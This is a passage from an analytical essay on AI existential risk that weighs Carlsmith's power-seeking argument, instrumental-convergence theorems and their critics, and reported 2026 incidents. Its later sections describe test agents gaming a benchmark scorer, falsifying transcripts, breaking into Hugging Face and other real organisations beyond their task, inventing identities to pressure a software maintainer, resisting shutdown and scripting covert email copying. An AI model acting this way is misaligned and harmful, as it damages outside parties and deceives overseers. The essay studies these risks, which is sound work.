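Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when Häggström wrote. He thinks three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver. The driver's odds are known, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The AI decision also puts billions of lives at stake instead of four. And the driver asks for permission, while Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström seems right about the odds and the permission, but the stakes are less clear-cut because a useful AI system offers far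 more than five minutes saved. In Jones's models, a large enough benefit can make a 1% risk worth taking.

Even if the driver has good reason to think the jump is worth it, perhaps because one passenger urgently needs a hospital, it still matters whether he asks. The size of the risk and the benefit determine whether the passengers would be wise to agree, but they don't give him the right to decide for them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter", partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Someone with that limit can reasonably take the gamble with their own life, but it also risks the lives of people whose limits are different.

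Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. A patient can refuse a medical treatment without depriving anyone else of it, but if each of eight billion people could veto an AI model, no one could ever release one. The same rule would have blocked most of the technology that made the world richer. Häggström therefore looks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He wrote in August 2025 that nothing of the kind existed. Nuclear power offers a more modest precedent. A plant's neighbours don't each agree to its risks, but a public agency sets the limits rather than the company that profits from the plant.

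Even legitimate consent to one release wouldn't be enough, because the risk accumulates across releases. If every new model carried a separate 2% chance of extinction, the total chance would exceed 50% after 35 releases. A limit on risk has to cover all releases, including those from competing companies, and no single company can set or enforce such a limit. Someone could therefore estimate the total risk at half a percent, consider it worth taking for the benefits, and still object to a few companies taking it on everyone else's behalf.

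## The argument from AI systems that seek power

Many estimates of existential risk from AI start from the worry that AI systems with unintended aims will take power away from humans, because power helps with almost any aim. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided this worry into six premises and gave each one a probability. He is a philosopher who was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research. Defenders and critics of the argument still tend to start from his version.

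He compares the danger with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up. Unlike contamination, a capable AI system with the wrong aims might try to stop people from fixing the problem.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about what he calls APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to work out which actions serve their objectives. They are strategically aware, meaning they can predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people switching them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the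 board.

Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
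| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but modest increases in the individual probabilities would be enough to reach 10%, such as raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. He has since taken a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character, and he explains the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

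For the first premise he relies mostly on forecasts, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a better than 65% chance by 2070. One objection is that progress could stall. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, mention two reasons people give for expecting this: planning may require a fundamentally different design rather than larger language models, and developers may run out of human-written text to train on. They reply that such obstacles might delay powerful AI by decades but are less likely to hold it back for millennia. They also think AI may be dangerous without being superintelligent, since millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be a threat if they ran much of the economy and its weapons. AI systems have improved quickly since 2021, which has made the premise easier to believe.

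The case for the second premise is that planning is useful. Running a company or a research programme means choosing actions for their effects in situations nobody has met before, and a system that can't do this can't do much of the work people would pay for. But people have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. Self-driving cars work with little understanding of their surroundings, and a collection of specialised tools might likewise replace a chief executive without any of the tools planning. Carlsmith replies that the collection itself could be an APS system. If one tool proposes plans, another predicts their profits, a third checks their legality and a fourth assigns the tasks, then together they plan strategically even though none does so alone. He gives this premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because agents might turn out not to be very useful. That looks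 less likely now that companies let them negotiate contracts.

Premise 3 is about the difficulty of alignment. Training selects for a measurable score, so developers don't directly choose the system's objectives. However, the system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters. Developers can restrict those situations, train hard against any power-seeking they observe, and find many of the remaining problems in tests. They might still deploy a dangerous system because it hides its objectives, because they overestimate their ability to control it, or because they know the danger but a competitor is about to release a similar system. Carlsmith is unsure how common deception would be, since it requires a system whose objectives give it a reason to get deployed and that can fool people who are looking for deception. This uncertainty is a large part of why he gives the premise only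 40%.

The trillion dollars in premise 4 is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and almost everyone involved would have strong reasons to prevent a loss that large. But the outcome depends heavily on the least careful developers. If premises 2 and 3 are true, some developer will have a very tempting but dangerous product, and more careful companies will feel pressure to keep up. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change.

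A trillion dollars of damage is still far from the loss of human control. People respond to disasters with recalls, laws and sometimes bans. Nuclear accidents led the US to use much less nuclear power than it might have, and most countries have avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. He gives premise 5 only 40% because he takes this capacity for correction seriously, but he describes several ways it could fail. Capability might increase too quickly for anyone to learn from accidents. Safe methods might cost more, so that careful developers fall behind. And a misaligned system might behave well for years after its release, giving no warning until open power-seeking was worth the risk of detection.

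The sixth premise is less disputed than the others, but it could still be false. Very intelligent systems might converge on good aims, or they might live valuable lives of their own, like the AI successors in the discussion of definitions. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence by itself leads to good aims. An AI system built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes smarter, even if it learns what humans mean by "good" and "right". He accepts that humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, as long as people choose to do so, but he worries that AI systems could impose the change on them.

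For anyone who now regards the first two premises as settled, the other four give a probability of 9.9%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI systems will seek power and whether people can stop them.

### Why power helps with almost any aim

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes more capable, develops better technology and acquires more resources. The argument doesn't require the agent to hate anyone or to have a survival instinct. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being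 switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system that controls an electrical grid and has a flaw in its objectives. During certain storms it sends power only to town A, although its designers also wanted it to supply town B. This could do a lot of harm, but it doesn't threaten humanity. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to improve its plans, or stops engineers from taking it offline. A system that plans strategically and can see that these steps would help will take them unless something rules them out. Training might do that, but he suspects it would be "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep ignoring useful options that it fully understood.

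A common objection is that humans are intelligent, yet most don't try to take over the world. He answers that this has a lot to do with opportunity. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company because the odds are terrible, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The reply is good but incomplete, because crossing the street doesn't hurt anybody, while the worry about AI is that it would take power at everyone else's expense.

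Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known results come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises them. Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision problem, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on which state it is in. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as:

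Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent gets if it starts at s and acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being at s. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In plain terms, a state has a lot of power if it is a good place to start from whatever the agent's goals turn out to be.

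They then prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most reward functions, and that under certain conditions moving towards those states tends to be the best choice. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in forever, and each of the four states has a different reward, assigned at random. If the agent cares enough about the future, its best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. For three quarters of the possible goals, that state is in the room, so the best policy avoids shutdown. If the room has 99 states, the proportion rises to 99%.

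These results assume an agent that always makes the best possible choice in a world with a finite number of states. "Most" reward functions means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, and each shuffle counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to train a system with that goal. Humans also don't appear in the theorems. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

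### From some power to all of it

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who appeal to instrumental convergence conflate three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power. The third, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many of them would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, but the usual evidence mostly supports the first.

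He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals doesn't sacrifice all the others to serve one. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seriously pursues control of the world. An argument that an AI would seek power therefore has to show that the AI's other goals wouldn't hold it back.

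He doesn't think the theorems can show this. In one of his objections, he replaces the single shutdown state in the room example with 97 harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can't leave. The room still has three states, so 97% of the possible goals now favour counting sheep. If that result is a reliable guide to behaviour, the danger is easy to fix by giving every AI system enough of these harmless states. If it isn't, perhaps because a sophisticated agent would see that all 97 states are much the same, then counting states was never a good reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

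Thorstad also objects to counting every shuffle of an agent's goals equally. Someone who would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her isn't just lucky to have avoided the opposite preference, and listing more ways to harm her doesn't make them more likely to do it. Upbringing shapes people's values, just as training shapes an AI system's goals. The theorems leave out training, so on their own they are weak evidence about any system a company would actually build. This criticism seems right.

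The informal argument starts from the claim that training often produces the wrong goals, rather than from a count of possible goals. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face, flipped the block over instead of stacking it on a blue one. Sometimes a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that errors like these will continue. But a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, and it wouldn't destroy anything. He wants a reason to expect errors large enough that an AI system would accept the loss of human control in pursuit of its goals.

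He also doubts that language models will make the crude mistakes of earlier systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if cheating helped it reach its goal. A model can explain why tampering with a test is wrong and still do it if its training rewarded tampering. The risk depends on how real systems behave when nobody asks them about ethics.

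Thorstad also attacks a broader claim than the one Carlsmith makes. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power, so it could be true even if power-seeking were rare. This only partly answers Thorstad's objection, because a few rogue systems would be easier to stop than many. Someone who expects only a few should therefore give premise 5 a lower probability.

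An argument can fall short of proof without its conclusion being very unlikely. Suppose Thorstad persuades you to cut premise 3 from 40% to 10% and premise 4 from 65% to 30%. Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to 0.6%, which is still above one in a thousand. To reach one in a thousand with the other premises unchanged, the probability that both 3 and 4 are true would have to fall from 26% to about 0.5%. You would have to be almost certain that AI systems won't seek power on a large scale, and Thorstad doesn't try to establish that in the paper.

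### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the risk is far higher than Carlsmith does. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill every human. They want an international halt to work that could lead to superintelligence.

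Like Carlsmith's argument, the book's argument starts from the fact that developers don't choose a system's aims directly. Training favours whatever aims produce good results at the time, and these can later differ from the intended aims. The book compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. The sweeteners would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure, and the book argues that a superintelligence's final preferences would be just as hard to predict.

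Very few of those preferences would be best served by a world full of healthy, free humans. People use land and energy that the system could use for other things, and they might also build a rival superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose the conflict even though nobody can say in advance how, much as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without predicting the moves. They also think there would be no second attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first superintelligence that got out of control.

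Yudkowsky and Soares in effect treat premises 3 to 6 of Carlsmith's argument as close to certain. If each of those four premises is given a probability of 95%, their product is 81%, compared with 9.9% on Carlsmith's numbers. Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith deliberately includes APS systems that might not be very threatening, while Yudkowsky and Soares discuss only systems far beyond human ability, so someone could accept both estimates without contradiction.

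One criticism of the comparison with evolution is that developers can watch a system's behaviour, change its training and try again, whereas natural selection had no plan and couldn't inspect human minds. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, which did nothing to guide the evolution of humans. The philosopher Will MacAskill also objects to the comparison in his review of the book, and adds that an imperfectly aligned system wouldn't necessarily try to take over. This is close to Thorstad's question about degree. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that small errors matter more as a system becomes more powerful, because it can reshape the world to suit exactly what it values. That is plausible for a system that pushes its goals as far as possible, but less so for one with several modest goals, and they don't prove that training will produce the first kind.

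Another criticism is that the argument needs a sharp break between systems too weak to take over and systems too strong to stop. If capability increases gradually, developers can test their methods on systems nearly as capable as the next ones, and use the earlier systems to help monitor the later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that lessons from weaker systems may fail when they matter most. A system that can't escape has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do once it can. This reply has some force, and Carlsmith makes nearly the same point about deployed systems that bide their time. But it only shows that safety is hard to verify, which doesn't make catastrophe almost certain.

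### How the form of the argument moves the number

Instead of asking how a catastrophe could happen, Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity could survive. They describe four ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- With alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
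- With oversight, people reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals do.

All four must fail for AI to destroy humanity, and they see serious problems with each. Recent progress and the money behind it count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by breaking it. Alignment has to survive competition for scarce resources, and even if a harmless superintelligence flew off into space, the labs would go back to work on one they could use. Oversight depends on fallible people and machines, and small chances of failure add up over time.

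If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each protection works given that the earlier ones have failed, then:

P(destruction) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

The table assumes that all four chances are equal.

| Chance that each protection works, given that the earlier ones failed | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 68% | About 1% |
| 82% | About 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% |
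| 97% | About one in a million |

Someone who has no idea whether each protection would work, and so gives each an even chance, puts the risk above 6%. To get the risk below one in a thousand, they must give each protection about an 82% chance. This is more demanding than it sounds for the last protection, because they must be 82% confident that people could detect and disable the most powerful systems ever built, even if science had put up no barrier, attempts at a ban had failed and those systems had dangerous goals. Cappelen and colleagues think 90% for every protection is unreasonably optimistic. They also point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance needs a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%.

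They hope that this approach will shift the burden of proof, so that optimists have to explain how humanity survives instead of just calling disaster stories speculative. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, since both methods multiply the probabilities of things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. His numbers fit roughly into their four categories. He gives a 35% chance to a technical plateau and 20% to the absence of strong incentives, the nearest thing in his argument to a cultural plateau. Premises 3 and 4 together imply a 74% chance that AI systems don't seek power on a large scale. Premises 5 and 6 imply a 62% chance that even if they do, the result isn't an existential catastrophe. He is therefore much more optimistic about alignment than someone who gives every protection 50%. This optimism, more than the format, explains why his first estimate was lower than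 his critics might expect from someone so worried.

The number of premises still affects the result when people are unsure what probabilities to assign. If every premise gets 50%, the combined probability is 1.6% with six premises, 6.25% with four and 12.5% with three, although nothing about AI has changed. People are also reluctant to give any premise more than about 90%, even when a higher probability is justified. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty multiply to 12%. An author can therefore make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

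Fewer premises don't necessarily make an estimate better, because one vague premise can contain several unstated conditions that all have to be true. Carlsmith tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises. He notes that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, for example if someone builds an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

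*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, divides the possibilities differently and estimates about a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if developers build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) by 2070. Carlsmith's original figures imply about 8% if his first premise is true, which is a similar condition. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the method, but both estimates come from people who were already thinking hard about AI risk. Carlsmith says most of the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it.

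Multiplication can also make the risk look too small when the steps are connected. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of the four protections fails 80% of the time, and an even chance that it's easy to control, in which case each fails 20% of the time. Taken separately, each protection fails half the time, and multiplying four halves gives 6.25%. But all four fail together 41% of the time in the hard case and 0.16% of the time in the easy case, so the true risk is about 21%. Each failure makes the hard case more likely, which raises the chance of failure from 50% for the first protection to 68%, 76% and 79% for the others. Multiplying these conditional figures gives the correct risk, but it's easy to forget to update on an imagined failure. Carlsmith lists this among the main dangers of his method.

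He also combined low and high guesses for all six premises, which gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. All of these answers are above one in a thousand, but they come from one person's idea of a reasonable range, and a committed sceptic would start with lower guesses.

The two analyses also cover different periods. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. Oversight looks much less likely to last that long than to last a century. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a hundred years but only a 5% chance of lasting three thousand.

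## What the behaviour of real AI systems shows

When Carlsmith published his estimates in 2021, he had to argue for premises 3 and 4 largely from first principles because there were no highly capable agents to observe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each found that agents had attacked real organisations during its own tests. These incidents are much stronger evidence about whether training produces unwanted power-seeking than about whether humanity could stop it.

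### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent is told about a weakness in a piece of software and has to use it to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the open internet. It ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

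About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest used the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. When METR writes that an agent believed something, it is describing this reasoning, which may not capture everything that drives the agent's behaviour.

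Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them posted a request for help where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. One agent took over its predecessor's notes and began assigning work to others.

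The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, and submitting the flag would have been enough for full marks.

They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked. By 11 July they were inside its systems, and about 700 agents eventually took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity until 19 July.

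Warnings had begun in May, when agents in training started leaving each other notes. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a similar message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

### What the agents were after

METR used AI to analyse 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be trying mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these labels closely, and the two aims overlap. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions more. Either way, the agents were reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as the developers intended.

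METR's evidence suggests that the agents did consider what they were doing to be cheating, although an early report by Fortune (2026) suggested they might not have. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One agent continued anyway, reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." LeCun was therefore wrong that the agents did what their operators asked, though the test environment was leaky, as he said.

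This is also evidence against Thorstad's suggestion that an agent's other goals would hold it back. Ethical concerns sometimes changed what the agents did. One refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). But METR found that such concerns rarely limited the agents' behaviour. An agent considered alerting a human in only three to six transcripts, and no agent alerted one. GPT-4o's sensible answers to Thorstad's question are weak reassurance compared with how these agents behaved.

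The incident also supports instrumental convergence. In pursuit of a test score, the agents acquired internet access, other people's credentials, control of an internal OpenAI service and the help of hundreds of other agents. Of the 100 agents METR analysed, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

The agents didn't consistently try to keep themselves running, though. Several sacrificed their own runs to give the others information about the scorer, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. This is compatible with the prediction that agents will protect themselves, because in that theory survival is useful only as a means to a goal. Hundreds of near-identical agents shared the goal here, so the rest could keep pursuing it if one was switched off.

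There is less evidence that the agents sought power for its own sake. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after others found no connection between it and the programs they had been assigned to hack, although its run ended soon afterwards. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide from humans.

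Those findings are less certain than they look. METR had too much material to read by hand, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. METR also had no access to the main research model. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems over the next few days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing this as OpenAI losing control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure.

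OpenAI's account of the training is the strongest evidence for premise 3. When OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. As Carlsmith feared, training reinforced behaviour that scored well instead of the intended behaviour. This doesn't show how hard the problem is to fix, because OpenAI found much of the cheating only in the later review.

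The incident supports only part of premise 4, which requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, and provides almost no support for premise 5. People regained control within days. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible losses at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but still below Carlsmith's threshold.

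### Attacks found in other tests

The Hugging Face agents mostly tried to deceive software, but in a test AISI ran later that month, an agent tried to deceive people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

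In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considers this the clearest case it has seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

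Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure reliably estimates how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent think it could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behaviour.

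*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The company found six runs, about 1 in 23,500, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, three in total. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

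The three models involved behaved differently once they saw signs that a target was real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet was real, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

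Anthropic calls these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That seems fair for most of what happened, since the models were told to attack and had good reason to think their targets were fictional. Anthropic's view is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

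Neither investigation found a system hiding its objectives from its developers so that they will deploy it, which is the kind of deception that matters most to Carlsmith's argument. But AISI's case makes such deception easier to imagine, because an agent that invents people to get its code approved already has some of the necessary skills.

### Experiments on shutdown and deception

Incidents are hard to interpret because nobody controls the conditions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown more directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, showed them a notice that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

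Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the problems and also accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When the two researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested, including o3, stopped interfering. But Schlatter and colleagues found that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to, and the rate reached 97% in some versions of the experiment. The models' behaviour seems more like that of Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it has a job to finish, and the results don't demonstrate a survival instinct.

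In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding important information or deliberately underperforming, across 26 kinds of test. After they trained the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour, o3's rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. This suggests that alignment training can greatly reduce such behaviour, which counts against premise 3. However, the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

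After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran a similar comparison, repeating ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and supporting software it uses in its products. In preliminary results, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with a strong, fixed desire for power, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If, hypothetically, the rate fell from 1 in 100 runs to 1 in 10,000, a million runs of similarly difficult tasks would still produce about 100 attacks.

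Instructions can also have a strong effect in the opposite direction, as an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs shows. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which cites the news site BleepingComputer, the company told agents to obtain official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the benchmark involved, and some posed as its staff. When the researchers substituted a copy of the site, some agents recognised the switch and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The instruction never to give up makes the result a poor guide to ordinary use, although a careless customer might well give the same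 instruction.

### Disclosures since September

In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, one of which involved removing an agent's "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents going out of bounds. OpenAI disputes the state's account and has pointed to its new safeguards (Centrum.cz, *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*). Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, a claim that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI*. These counts are not rates, because they depend on how many runs each company checked and what it counted as an incident, so a rising total may partly reflect better monitoring.

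On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may be a side effect of training meant to make models safer by teaching them to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in the material a model reads, but it isn't sure.

OpenAI had also planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. This is further evidence that alignment is difficult, but it also counts against the part of Carlsmith's argument in which developers find a dangerous system too tempting not to deploy. OpenAI's restraint was limited, though, since it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November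 (Zvi, *AI #195*).

Some people have started to blame rogue AI for ordinary technical failures. After disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the FAA in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

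### Why the incidents may not generalise

Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "low" in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which sets out its safety testing of the model. Some caution is warranted because the company is assessing its own product. But it also has far better access to the model than anyone else, and Hubinger, who fears extinction within a decade, agrees that the risk from present models is low. The rating is good evidence that this model won't cause a catastrophe, but it provides little evidence about the more capable systems that Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 describe.

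The attacks on real organisations in July also happened in tests with weakened safeguards, on tasks that asked agents to hack. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented its three incidents, and AISI found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. These results don't show that an agent handling a company's invoices has a one-in-five chance of attacking outsiders. But labs run their newest models internally before release, often with fewer restrictions, and the safeguards on public products won't help if a dangerous system first appears during that internal use.

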